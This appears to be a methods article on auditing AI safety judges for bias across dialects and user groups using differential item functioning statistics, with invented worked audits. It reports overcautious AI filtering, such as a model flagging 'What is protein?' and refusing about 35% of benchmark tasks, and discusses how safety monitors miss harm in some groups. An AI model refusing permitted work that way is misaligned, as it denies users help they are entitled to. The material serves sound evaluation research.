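# Testing automated safety judges for bias across question wordings and user groups

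## Automated safety judges and the errors that averages hide

A safety judge is a language model, or a classifier trained for the job, that labels or scores text for safety. Companies and researchers rely on them because chatbots produce far more text than people can read and most questions about safety have no answer key. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that safety evaluation at scale therefore depends almost entirely on language models acting as judges.

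The usual way to check a judge is to compare its labels with people's labels on a test set and report how often the two agree. Because that figure is an average over the whole set, a judge can do well on it and still go wrong on one kind of text, such as questions in a particular dialect, questions from people who struggle with reading and writing, or answers that mention one religious group. Similarly, an exam question can be unfairly hard for one group of pupils even if the exam as a whole works well. Educational testers look for such questions with a family of methods called differential item functioning (DIF). Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to language models, which takes some care because there is more than one way to match the parts of an exam to the parts of a safety evaluation.

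### What a judge receives, what it returns and who uses the result

A safety judge usually receives a user's question, the tested model's answer, and a rubric that explains what counts as unsafe. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) describes these inputs more generally as a task, some responses to evaluate, and a grading scheme. Some evaluations leave out the answer and ask the judge only whether the question is safe.

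Alloula and colleagues formally describe applying a rubric as two steps. The judge identifies the type and severity of harm in the text, then applies the policy's rule for that combination. In their example, the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" falls into the category of violence and hate, but their policy counts it as safe because it is neutral information and so has low severity. A judge can fail at the first step, for instance by misreading slang, or it can read the text correctly and then apply a different policy, typically one it learned in training.

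A judge's simplest output is a label, safe or unsafe. Other judges return a score. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 grade answers from 5 (a safe refusal) down to 1 (unsafe), with 0 for invalid answers, and counted a 4 or a 5 as safe. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave their judges two answers at a time and asked which was safer, allowing ties. Most evaluators prompt a general-purpose model to act as the judge. Others use specialised models, such as the one in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which classifies content against whatever policy the operator supplies.

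Developers use the verdicts in at least three ways, the most visible of which is the benchmark score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new model, gives a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's policies. Anthropic's equivalent report for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. A gap that small is sensitive to how answers are graded. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and notes that many of the answers behind the gap actively discouraged drug use but failed because they included procedural detail.

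Judges also work as live filters that block a request or send it to another model. They supply training signals too, and *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists alignment and preference learning among the standard uses of language-model judges. Training on a judge's scores makes a model more likely to give highly scored answers, so the model can pick up the judge's systematic errors.

### Missed harm and false alarms

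A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass a harmful text as safe, which is a missed harm (a false negative), or mark a harmless text as unsafe, which is a false alarm (a false positive). The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful texts that the judge passes as safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it marks as unsafe.

Judges can differ a lot in their mix of errors. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran four open safety judges on 100 answers. Three human annotators had labeled half of the answers harmful by majority vote. ShieldGemma, a classifier from Google, missed 50% of the harmful answers and raised false alarms on 10% of the harmless ones. The HarmBench benchmark's classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers but raised false alarms on 22% of the harmless ones.

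The two mistakes affect different people. Missed harm affects the user who receives a dangerous answer, or a third party if the user meant to hurt someone. In a benchmark, it also makes the tested model look safer than it is, which Eiras and colleagues call a "false sense of security". False alarms affect people with ordinary questions. In June 2026, a writer asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the question triggered a downgrade to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Filters can also distort capability tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the same model refused about 35% of the tasks in one such test, Agents' Last Exam, after flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

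Developers sometimes use one automated judge to measure another's errors. To estimate how often its cybersecurity filter blocks legitimate work, Anthropic sampled user traffic, used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, and counted how many of those the filter blocked. If the grading model misclassified one group's defensive work as an attack, the count would omit that group's false alarms.

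### How 95% agreement can conceal a failing group

The following numbers are invented. People and a judge have each labelled 2,000 answers, of which 100 respond to questions in a minority dialect.

| Dialect of the question | Answers | Harmful, according to people | Missed harm | False alarms | Agreement with people | Marked unsafe by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,900 | 760 | 38 (5% of harmful) | 30 (2.6% of harmless) | 96.4% | 752 (39.6%) |
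| Minority | 100 | 40 | 30 (75% of harmful) | 2 (3.3% of harmless) | 68% | 12 (12%) |
| All | 2,000 | 800 | 68 (8.5% of harmful) | 32 (2.7% of harmless) | 95% | 764 (38.2%) |

The judge agrees with people 95% of the time but misses three quarters of the harm in the minority dialect. Reporting missed harm separately from false alarms doesn't help much here, because the overall missed-harm rate is only 8.5%. If a group makes up 5% of the cases, a judge could even get all of that group's cases wrong and still reach 95% agreement.

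The effect is milder in real data. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote their test answers as stories, the accuracy of the judge WildGuard fell from 93% to 91%, but the share of harmful answers it missed rose from 2% to 12%. With 50 harmful answers, that is a rise from one miss to six. A drop in false alarms offset most of the effect of these extra misses on accuracy.

A judge can also reach high agreement with people for the wrong reason. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a test set in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. A judge that had only learned to associate apologies with safety would agree with people very often on that set, but the agreement would not carry over to data without the apologies. For medical uses, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) therefore treats alignment with experts as only a first step. It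 calls for a second round of tests, on matters such as equity between patients, and would block riskier deployments if any critical test is missing.

### Impact and DIF

The last column of the table could mislead someone who had only the judge's verdicts. The judge rated 12% of answers unsafe in the minority dialect and 39.6% in the standard one, which would suggest that the model behaves far better in the minority dialect. Testers call a raw difference between groups "impact". It may reflect a real difference between the groups, a fault in the measurement, or both.

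DIF is a difference that remains after matching on the quality being measured. In an exam, that means comparing pupils of equal ability. For a safety judge, it means comparing equally harmful answers and checking whether the verdicts still depend on the group. Testers call the baseline group (here, the standard dialect) the reference group and the group under scrutiny (here, the minority dialect) the focal group. In the invented data, people found 40% of the answers harmful in each group, so the raw gap comes from the judge. The judge catches 95% of harmful answers in one dialect and 25% in the other, which is a large DIF.

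If people had instead found only 10 of the 100 minority-dialect answers harmful, and the judge had made errors on those 100 answers at the same rates as in the standard dialect, it would again have marked about 12 answers unsafe. The impact would be the same as before, but there would be no DIF.

A judge can also miss much of the harm in one group without producing a noticeable gap. If 80 of the 100 answers were harmful and the judge caught half of them, with no false alarms, it would mark 40% of the answers unsafe. The two groups' rates would be almost identical, even though the judge missed half of the harmful answers in one group. The raw gap alone therefore can't show whether a judge is biased.

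### Question, answer or verdict

Suppose a developer rewrites a set of test questions in another dialect, runs the model and the judge again, and gets a lower safety score. The difference could come from the user's question, the tested model's answer, or the judge's verdict. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly distinguishes between biases in the judge, the model under evaluation and the task.

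A rewritten or translated question may no longer mean the same thing as the original. Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, and traced some of the most extreme differences between languages to severe mistranslations.

Even a faithful translation will usually get a different answer, since the tested model is responding to different words. In the same study, xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers reviewed 300 prompts and answers from the model configurations that were least safe in English, and found that the judge's labels were correct. The English answers complied in detail, while the answers in languages with less training data were short refusals. In those cases the gap came from the models' behaviour rather than from the judge being lenient towards Bengali, and an unbiased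 judge should report it.

Replacing the judge can also change a score even when the answers stay the same, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. OpenAI similarly warns in its system card that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

A gap in safety scores between two wordings therefore doesn't show by itself that the judge is biased. The cleanest way to isolate the judge is to keep the answer fixed, change only the feature being tested, and see whether the verdict changes. Even then, a changed verdict may not be bias, because the same answer isn't always equally safe for everyone. Medical advice full of jargon may be fine for a nurse but risky for a patient who can't understand it.

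### Four ways to carry DIF over from exams

With safety judges, one model writes the answers and another grades them. The analyst therefore has to decide what to treat as the test taker and what to treat as the test items, though both are obvious in an ordinary exam. The four main choices lead to different research questions.

| Translation | What the analyst compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
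| Rubric criteria as items, graded answers as test-takers | Scores on one criterion for equally harmful answers from different groups | Does this criterion work differently for one group's answers? |
| Judges as raters | A judge's strictness towards each group, relative to its overall strictness | Is this judge harsher or more lenient towards one group than its general severity predicts? |
| Test prompts as items, tested models as test-takers | Results on one prompt in different languages or wordings, for models that are equally safe overall | Is this prompt harder to handle safely in one language or wording? |
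| Graded cases as items, human and machine judges as the two groups | Verdicts on one case from people and from machines, after allowing for general differences between them | Do machine judges treat this particular case differently from people? |

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten survey questions about social media comments, covering topics from disrespect to calls for genocide. The survey questions are the items, the comments are what is measured, and the language models are the raters. An analyst can then look for problems with a single question or for differential rater functioning, where a rater treats a whole group differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also treats language models as raters, in essay scoring.

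Zhang and colleagues use the third translation, with 61 model configurations as the test-takers and languages as the groups. Their method is good at finding prompts that produce odd results in one language. But the judge is part of the measurement, so if it were lenient towards certain content in Thai, that leniency could look like a property of the Thai prompt. Partly for this reason, the researchers compared GPT-5.2's labels with labels from human annotators and two other models.

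Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, come close to the fourth. They took 1,600 news summaries that people had rated, collected ratings from 17 language models, and asked whether the same cases were difficult for both groups. Their method is related to DIF but is not strictly DIF, because they fitted a separate statistical model to each group and compared how far the ratings differed from each model's predictions. It addresses the same concern that people and machines may agree on average and still have trouble with different cases.

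### Measurement invariance

All four translations look for violations of one condition. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take its definition from the psychometrician William Meredith. A score X is measurement invariant if, for every level of the trait and every group,

$$F(X \mid \text{trait}, \text{group}) = F(X \mid \text{trait})$$

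Here F is the distribution of the score, or how likely each possible value is, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula means that the distribution of scores given the trait and the group is the same as the distribution given the trait alone. For a safety judge, this means that once you know how harmful an answer is, learning which group it belongs to doesn't change the verdict you should expect.

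The invented judge fails this condition, which has to hold at every level of harm. The chance of an "unsafe" verdict on a harmful answer is 95% in one dialect and 25% in the other, although the chances for a harmless answer are nearly equal, at 2.6% and 3.3%. A gap that changes with the level of harm, as this one does, is called nonuniform DIF, and a gap of constant size is called uniform DIF.

Sühr and colleagues stress that invariance can fail either because the instrument is flawed or because the trait itself is a different thing in the two groups. The second explanation is plausible for safety judges, since people from different communities do not always agree on what is harmful. Testing for invariance is also difficult in practice because nobody can observe "true harmfulness" directly. An analyst has to match answers on a substitute, such as human labels or a score built from many verdicts.

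## How differential item functioning is calculated

Every procedure for calculating DIF matches the two groups on the quality being measured, then checks whether a gap remains between their results on an item. The procedures differ mainly in how they match the groups and in the units they report the gap in, which can be percentage points, odds, or a shift in the item's difficulty.

An invented audit can show how they all work. A judge has marked 800 answers as safe or unsafe. Half respond to questions in standard English (the reference group) and half to questions in a dialect (the focal group). People have sorted the answers into low, medium and high harm, and these levels serve as the matching variable. The judge's verdict is the test item, and the answers take the place of pupils. "Flagged" means the judge marked an answer unsafe.

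| Harm, according to people | Standard English, flagged | Dialect, flagged | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 5 |
| Medium | 40 of 100 (40%) | 57 of 100 (57%) | 17 |
| High | 80 of 100 (80%) | 178 of 200 (89%) | 9 |
| All | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 245 of 400 (61.25%) | 28.75 |

The raw gap of 28.75 points is larger than the gap at any single level of harm because the dialect group has twice as many high-harm answers as the standard group and half as many low-harm ones. Even a fair judge would flag more of the dialect answers.

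### Splitting the raw gap by standardization

The simplest way to remove the effect of the mix of harm levels is to apply the standard group's flag rate at each level to the dialect answers. The judge would then have flagged 5% of the 100 low-harm dialect answers, 40% of the 100 medium ones and 80% of the 200 high ones. That makes 5 + 40 + 160 = 205 answers, or 51.25% of the dialect group.

This figure divides the 28.75-point raw gap into two parts. The 18.75 points from 32.5% to 51.25% come from the different mix of harm, and the 10 points from 51.25% to 61.25% remain after matching. About a third of the raw gap is therefore DIF.

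Neil Dorans and Edward Kulick developed this method, called standardization, at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. Dorans and Kulick (1983), in *Assessing Unexpected Differential Item Performance of Female Candidates*, applied it to men's and women's answers to the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and to a test of written English. They returned to the SAT in Dorans and Kulick (1986), in *Demonstrating the Utility of the Standardization Approach*. The index is a weighted average of the gaps at each level:

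$$D_{STD} = \frac{\sum_k n_{Fk}\,(P_{Fk} - P_{Rk})}{\sum_k n_{Fk}}$$

Here k is the level of harm, P_Fk and P_Rk are the shares of focal and reference answers that the judge flags at that level, and n_Fk is the number of focal answers at that level. For the invented judge, the formula gives (100 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.17 + 200 × 0.09) / 400 = 0.10, or 10 points. A common rule of thumb in testing is to inspect an item when the index passes 5 points in either direction, and to look very carefully at anything beyond 10.

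The index depends on the weights. Weighting by the focal group's numbers gives 10 points, which over 400 answers comes to the 40 extra flags the dialect answers actually received. Weighting by the reference group's numbers would give the same judge an index of 9 points, because more weight would fall on the low-harm answers, where the gap is small. Both figures are valid, so an audit has to state which weights it used.

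### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Percentage-point gaps are a flawed measure of how differently a judge behaves because rates close to 0% or 100% have little room to differ, so the same underlying tendency produces a small gap at one level of harm and a large gap at another. Odds avoid much of this problem. The odds of a flag are the number of flagged answers divided by the number passed. At medium harm, they are 40/60, or 0.67, for standard answers and 57/43, or 1.33, for dialect answers. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.50, so the odds of a flag for a standard answer are half those for an equally harmful dialect answer.

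The statisticians Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised a way to combine odds ratios from several tables in 1959, for studies of disease. Holland and Thayer (1988), in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, brought it to test questions. The analyst makes one two-by-two table for each level of the matching variable, with the groups in the rows and the verdicts in the columns:

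| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | A | B |
| Focal group | C | D |

The common odds ratio, written α, then combines the tables:

$$\alpha_{MH} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

N_k is the total number of answers at level k. The odds ratio within a single table is AD/BC. Summing the numerators and denominators separately before dividing gives more weight to levels with more information and keeps a nearly empty table from dominating the result.

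| Harm | A | B | C | D | N | AD/N | BC/N | Odds ratio at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 190 | 10 | 90 | 300 | 3.00 | 6.33 | 0.47 |
| Medium | 40 | 60 | 57 | 43 | 200 | 8.60 | 17.10 | 0.50 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 178 | 22 | 300 | 5.87 | 11.87 | 0.49 |
| Sum | | | | | 800 | 17.47 | 35.30 | |

The common odds ratio is 17.47 / 35.30, or about 0.49. A value of 1 would mean no DIF. The three odds ratios are nearly identical even though the gaps in points were 5, 17 and 9, so whether a gap is constant depends on the scale. Most DIF methods use odds or their logarithm, and on that scale this judge shows uniform DIF.

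Some gap would appear by chance even with a fair judge, so the procedure includes a significance test. If the group made no difference, the flags at each level would fall on the two groups in proportion to their sizes. At low harm, for example, the judge flagged 20 of 300 answers, and the standard group supplied 200 of the 300, so one would expect it to receive 13.3 of the 20 flags. The test compares the expected and actual totals:

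$$\chi^2_{MH} = \frac{\left(\left|\sum_k A_k - \sum_k E(A_k)\right| - 0.5\right)^2}{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(A_k)}$$

$$E(A_k) = \frac{n_{Rk}\, m_k}{N_k}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(A_k) = \frac{n_{Rk}\, n_{Fk}\, m_k\,(N_k - m_k)}{N_k^2\,(N_k - 1)}$$

E(A_k) is the expected number of flagged reference answers, Var(A_k) is the variance of that number, n_Rk and n_Fk are the group sizes, and m_k is the total number of flagged answers across both groups. The 0.5 corrects for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Over all three levels, the expected number of flags on standard answers is 147.8, and the judge gave 130. The variances sum to 24.8, so the statistic is 17.33² / 24.8, or about 12.1. With one degree of freedom, anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

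### The delta scale and the A, B and C classes

An odds ratio is awkward to read because it isn't symmetrical. Halving the odds gives 0.5 and doubling them gives 2, although the two effects are equally large. Taking the natural logarithm fixes this, since it turns them into −0.69 and +0.69. ETS also multiplies the logarithm by −2.35, which converts it to the "delta" scale on which the organisation has long expressed the difficulty of exam questions:

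$$D_{MH} = -2.35 \ln(\alpha_{MH})$$

The invented judge's value is −2.35 × ln(0.495), or 1.65. In an exam, a negative value means the question is harder for the focal group. Here a flag takes the place of a correct answer, so the positive value means the judge flags dialect answers more readily than equally harmful standard ones.

ETS sorts items into three classes, using both the size of the effect and how certain it is.

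| Class | Rule | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | The delta value is below 1 in size, or does not differ significantly from 0 | Negligible |
| B | Everything that is neither A nor C | Moderate |
| C | The delta value is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1 | Large |

In terms of odds, a delta value of 1 means that one group has about 1.53 times the odds of the other, and 1.5 means about 1.89 times. The invented judge, at 1.65, is over both lines. To apply the second half of the rule for class C, though, the analyst needs a standard error, which measures how much the delta value would vary between samples of this size:

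$$SE(D_{MH}) = 2.35\,\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k \left(A_kD_k + \alpha B_kC_k\right)\left(A_k + D_k + \alpha(B_k + C_k)\right)/N_k^2}{2\left(\sum_k A_kD_k/N_k\right)^2}}$$

In this audit, the standard error is 0.465. The delta value is 3.6 standard errors from 0, so the judge isn't in class A. But the value exceeds 1 by only 0.65, or 1.40 standard errors, and the one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645, so the judge is in class B.

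If the audit had covered 1,600 answers with the same percentages in every cell, the delta value would still be 1.65, but the standard error would fall to 0.33. Delta would then exceed 1 by 1.99 standard errors, which would put the judge in class C. Someone who reads only the letter could conclude that the judge did worse in the larger audit, when only the amount of data differs.

The rule for class C is deliberately cautious because it was made to flag exam questions that a tester might have to throw away. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule often has low detection rates even when samples are large. In the invented audit, if the judge's true delta value were exactly 1.65, an audit of 800 answers would put the judge in class C only about 40% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 answers about 63% of the time. A report on a safety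 judge should therefore give the delta value and its standard error next to the class.

### Logistic regression

Mantel-Haenszel needs the matching variable in a small number of levels. That is easy when people have used three labels, but if each answer has a harm score from 0 to 100, the analyst has to cut the scale into bins and loses the differences inside each one. Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed logistic regression for DIF in 1990. It can use the score as it stands, and it can also test whether the gap changes with the level of harm. The full model has three terms:

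$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 H + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (H \times G)$$

P is the probability that the judge flags the answer, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, in units called logits. H is the level of harm, here −1 for low, 0 for medium and 1 for high. G is the group, 0 for standard English and 1 for dialect. The β values are numbers that software estimates from the data:

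- β₀ is the log-odds of a flag for a medium-harm answer in standard English.
- β₁ is how much the log-odds rise with each step of harm in standard English.
- β₂ is the gap between dialect and standard answers at medium harm, where H is 0.
- β₃ is how much that gap changes with each step of harm.

The analyst usually fits the model in three stages, first with harm alone, then with group added, then with the product of harm and group added as well. The item shows DIF if adding both the group and product terms improves the fit by more than chance would. A group coefficient (β₂) clearly different from zero, with a product coefficient (β₃) near zero, suggests uniform DIF. A β₃ that differs from zero indicates nonuniform DIF.

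For the invented judge, adding both terms improves the fit by a chi-square value of about 12.7. This exceeds 5.99, the 5% threshold with two degrees of freedom, so there is DIF. β₃ is −0.04 with a standard error of 0.27, so there is no sign that the gap changes with harm. Without the product term, β₂ is about 0.7. Raising e to that power gives 2.0, so a dialect answer has twice the odds of a flag. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio of 0.49 showed the same result, but with the odds for standard answers divided by the odds for dialect answers.

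The two methods agree closely here, but logistic regression with H coded as −1, 0 and 1 also assumes that the log-odds of a flag change by the same amount from low to medium harm as from medium to high. For standard answers, it predicts flag rates of about 6%, 35% and 82%, which are close enough to the actual rates of 5%, 40% and 80% not to distort the result. When the fit is worse, the analyst can give each harm level its own intercept or add a nonlinear term for H.

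The coding of H also changes what β₂ means. If H ran from 0 to 2, β₂ would be the gap at low harm. This makes little difference with uniform DIF, but when the gap varies with harm, shifting the zero point can make a significant β₂ insignificant. Analysts therefore shouldn't interpret β₂ alone when β₃ is clearly different from zero.

### A judge whose errors cancel out

The gap could realistically change direction for a safety judge. A judge that handles a dialect poorly might both flag harmless slang as a threat and miss real threats. The next table keeps the earlier standard-English results and replaces only the dialect verdicts.

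| Harm | Standard English, flagged | Dialect, flagged | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 200 (5%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | +10 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0 | 1.00 |
| High | 80 of 100 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | −10 | 1.71 |

This judge is too strict on harmless dialect answers and too lenient on harmful ones. If we treat the low-harm answers as safe and the high-harm answers as unsafe, its false-alarm rate is three times as high for dialect answers, and its missed-harm rate rises from 20% to 30%.

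The Mantel-Haenszel method detects no differential item functioning. The two sums in the formula are both 30.83, so the common odds ratio is exactly 1, the delta value is 0, and the judge is in class A. Standardization detects little more, with an index of −2.5 points. Both methods average over the levels of harm, so positive gaps at some levels offset negative gaps at others.

Logistic regression detects the pattern that Mantel-Haenszel missed. β₃ is now −0.85 (standard error 0.25), so the gap shrinks and then reverses as harm increases. β₂ is only 0.17 (standard error 0.19), and a model without the product term would also have missed the pattern. As Zumbo (2007) explains in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, Mantel-Haenszel assumes no interaction between group and ability, whereas logistic regression allows for one.

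The cancellation is exact only because of the numbers chosen for this example. With a different mix of harmless and harmful answers in the dialect group, the average would show some of the gap but still understate it. Nonuniform DIF also doesn't have to change direction. A judge could be slightly too strict on harmless dialect answers and much too strict on harmful ones. Mantel-Haenszel would then detect DIF, but its single estimate would overstate the bias on harmless answers and understate it on harmful ones.

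Other procedures can also find such patterns. *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* compared logistic regression with Mantel-Haenszel and the simultaneous item bias procedure in 384 simulated conditions, which varied the sample size, the size of the DIF, the difference in ability between the groups and other factors. Logistic regression and the simultaneous item bias procedure were equally powerful at detecting nonuniform DIF. With only three levels of harm, an analyst can also print the odds ratio for each level, as in the table above, and check whether the ratios agree.

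### Rasch and two-parameter models

The methods described so far rely on people to label each answer's level of harm. Item response theory (IRT) works without these labels if each answer has verdicts on many items, such as the criteria of a long rubric. An IRT model treats harmfulness as a hidden trait and estimates it from the whole pattern of verdicts.

The simplest version is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter logistic model or 1PL. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, write it as

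$$P(X_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

In the study, i is a language model taking a test, j is a test question, θ_i is the model's ability and b_j is the question's difficulty. X_ij is 1 if the model answers correctly. For a safety judge that applies a rubric, i could be the graded answer, θ_i its harmfulness, j a criterion and b_j the criterion's threshold. An answer whose harmfulness equals the threshold has a 50% chance of being flagged. Each logit of harmfulness above the threshold multiplies the odds of a flag by e, about 2.7.

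Zhang and colleagues use the same formula, but their test-takers are language models. θ is the model's "safety robustness", b is the hardness of the prompt, and the formula gives the probability of a safe response. The interpretation of a DIF result's sign therefore depends on the set-up. A higher b means that a criterion flags less when the items are criteria, but that a prompt is harder to handle safely when the items are prompts.

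The Rasch model gives all items equally steep curves. Real items differ, since some criteria separate harmful from harmless answers sharply and others barely do so. The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination value a for each item:

$$P(X_{ij} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

A large a_j makes the curve steep, so verdicts change quickly around the threshold, while a small a_j makes it flat, so the verdict is weak evidence of how harmful the answer is. The three-parameter model also adds a floor, which Dhar and colleagues use for the chance that a very weak model guesses the right answer. For a judge, the floor could represent the chance that it flags even completely harmless text.

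In these models, an item has DIF when its curves differ between the two groups. If only *b* differs, one curve is shifted from the other but has the same shape, which is uniform DIF. If *a* differs, one curve is steeper, so the two cross and the gap between them changes direction at that point.

Models with more parameters usually fit the data better, but some parameters are less trustworthy than others. Dhar and colleagues fitted all three statistical models to the results of more than 100 language models on two benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of general knowledge, each translated into several languages. They checked whether the questions ranked in the same order on each parameter across languages, using a scale where 1 means identical rankings and values near 0 mean no more agreement than chance. For the mathematics questions, difficulty scored 0.53 under the two-parameter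 model and discrimination only 0.19. Within each language, the models with more parameters still generally fitted better. Zhang and colleagues chose the two-parameter model for their safety data because it did better on standard measures that weigh fit against complexity.

The simpler Rasch model also has a drawback. *DIF detection*, which compares the Rasch and Mantel-Haenszel approaches, warns that under the Rasch model highly discriminating questions are biased in favour of high achievers. In a safety audit, an unusually sharp criterion could similarly look too strict on dialect answers if those answers were more harmful on average, even if its curve was the same in both groups.

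### Testing whether two groups have the same curve

Under the Rasch model, each item has only one value that can differ, so the test is short. The analyst estimates the threshold in each group and divides the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{b_F - b_R}{\sqrt{SE_F^2 + SE_R^2}}$$

b_F and b_R are the thresholds in the focal and reference groups, and SE_F and SE_R are their standard errors. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at ETS, described this test in 1980. Values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

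We can illustrate the calculation with the first invented judge by treating the people's labels as the hidden trait. In the logistic regression, one step of harm was worth about 2.1 logits, so low, medium and high harm sit at −2.1, 0 and 2.1. The judge's threshold is then 0.60 for standard answers and −0.11 for dialect answers, each with a standard error of about 0.14. A dialect answer needs to be 0.71 logits less harmful than a standard answer to have the same chance of a flag, and z is about −3.6. Raising e to the power of −0.71 gives 0.49, which matches the common odds ratio. When the Rasch model holds, the common odds ratio and the difference in thresholds express the same quantity on different scales.

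This comparison works only if both thresholds are on the same scale. The zero point of θ is arbitrary, and software often sets it to the average of the group it is analysing. In the invented audit, dialect answers are more harmful on average, by half a step or about 1.06 logits. If the analyst ran the software separately on each group, setting each average to 0, the thresholds would be about 1.12 and −0.64. The apparent DIF would be 1.76 logits, two and a half times the correct value, because it would include the difference in harm between the groups.

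Zumbo reports that analysts have mistakenly calculated a t statistic from two Rasch difficulties in published work without first putting them on a common scale. *Lord's chi-square DIF statistic*, a manual page by Beland, Magis and Raiche for a function in the R software, requires users to rescale the focal group's values first. Analysts usually do this with anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both groups. Dhar and colleagues, for example, used the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors, then tested each remaining question for a shift in difficulty relative to English. Because they ran so many tests, they also applied a correction that limits the share of false discoveries to 5%.

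The two-parameter model needs a test that covers both a and b. Lord's chi-square handles the two differences jointly:

$$\chi^2 = v^{\top}\,(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_F)^{-1}\,v, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} a_R - a_F \\ b_R - b_F \end{pmatrix}$$

The vector v holds the differences in discrimination and threshold. Σ_R and Σ_F are the covariance matrices of the estimates, which give the uncertainty of each value and how the errors in the two values vary together. The raised ⊤ turns the column into a row so that the result is a single number. The statistic is larger when the differences are large relative to their uncertainty. If the true curves are the same, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom.

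The judge whose errors cancelled out shows why the test should include the discrimination values. With the harm levels back at −1, 0 and 1, its threshold is 0.28 for standard answers and 0.33 for dialect answers. That difference is half a standard error, so an analyst comparing only thresholds would see no problem. The judge's discrimination is 2.13 for standard answers and 1.28 for dialect answers, so it is much worse at telling harmful from harmless text in the dialect. Lord's chi-square is about 11.8, roughly twice the 5% critical value of 5.99.

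The likelihood-ratio test compares the fit of two versions of the whole model, one with the item's values equal in both groups and one with them free to differ. If the free version fits better by more than chance would explain, the item shows DIF. Zumbo lists this test among the most common IRT methods for DIF.

Researchers can also use Lord's statistic to find items without DIF. Zhang and colleagues first removed prompts that nearly all or almost none of the models handled safely. For each remaining prompt, they calculated the statistic between English and every other language, then averaged the values across languages. They used the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors.

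### Ratings from 1 to 5

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no. The analyst can turn the scores into two classes, as Zhang and colleagues did when they counted a 4 or a 5 as safe, and then use any of the methods above. This loses some information. If a judge tends to give dialect answers a 4 where equally safe standard answers get a 5, the two classes hide the difference. If it tends to give dialect answers a 3 where standard answers get a 4, the one-point difference becomes a change from safe to unsafe.

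Standardization is the easiest method to extend to scores. Replacing the flag rates in the formula with average scores gives the standardized mean difference. Suppose 5 is the safest score, and a judge gives standard answers an average of 4.6 at low harm, 3.2 at medium and 1.8 at high, and dialect answers 4.4, 2.7 and 1.5. The gaps are −0.2, −0.5 and −0.3. Weighted by the original 100, 100 and 200 dialect answers, they average −0.325, so the judge scores dialect answers about a third of a point lower than standard answers at the same harm level. Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo (1997), in *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items*, evaluated this measure and two alternatives for items with more than two score categories. Like the original index, it can be near zero when gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

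Logistic regression has an ordinal version, which Zumbo (1999), in *A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)*, presents as part of a single framework for binary and ordinal scores. One common form models the odds of reaching each score or a higher one:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y \ge s)}{P(Y < s)} = \kappa_s + \beta_1 H + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (H \times G), \qquad s = 2, 3, 4, 5$$

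Y is the judge's score, and κ_s is a separate starting value for each of the four boundaries between scores. The other symbols mean the same as before, except that a negative β₂ now indicates a stricter judge, because higher scores are safer. A single β₂ covers all four boundaries, which is a reasonable summary when the judge shifts its whole scale for dialect answers. It can mislead when only one boundary moves, such as when the judge withholds 5s from dialect answers but otherwise scores them normally. An analyst who suspects this can run a separate binary regression at each boundary and compare the results.

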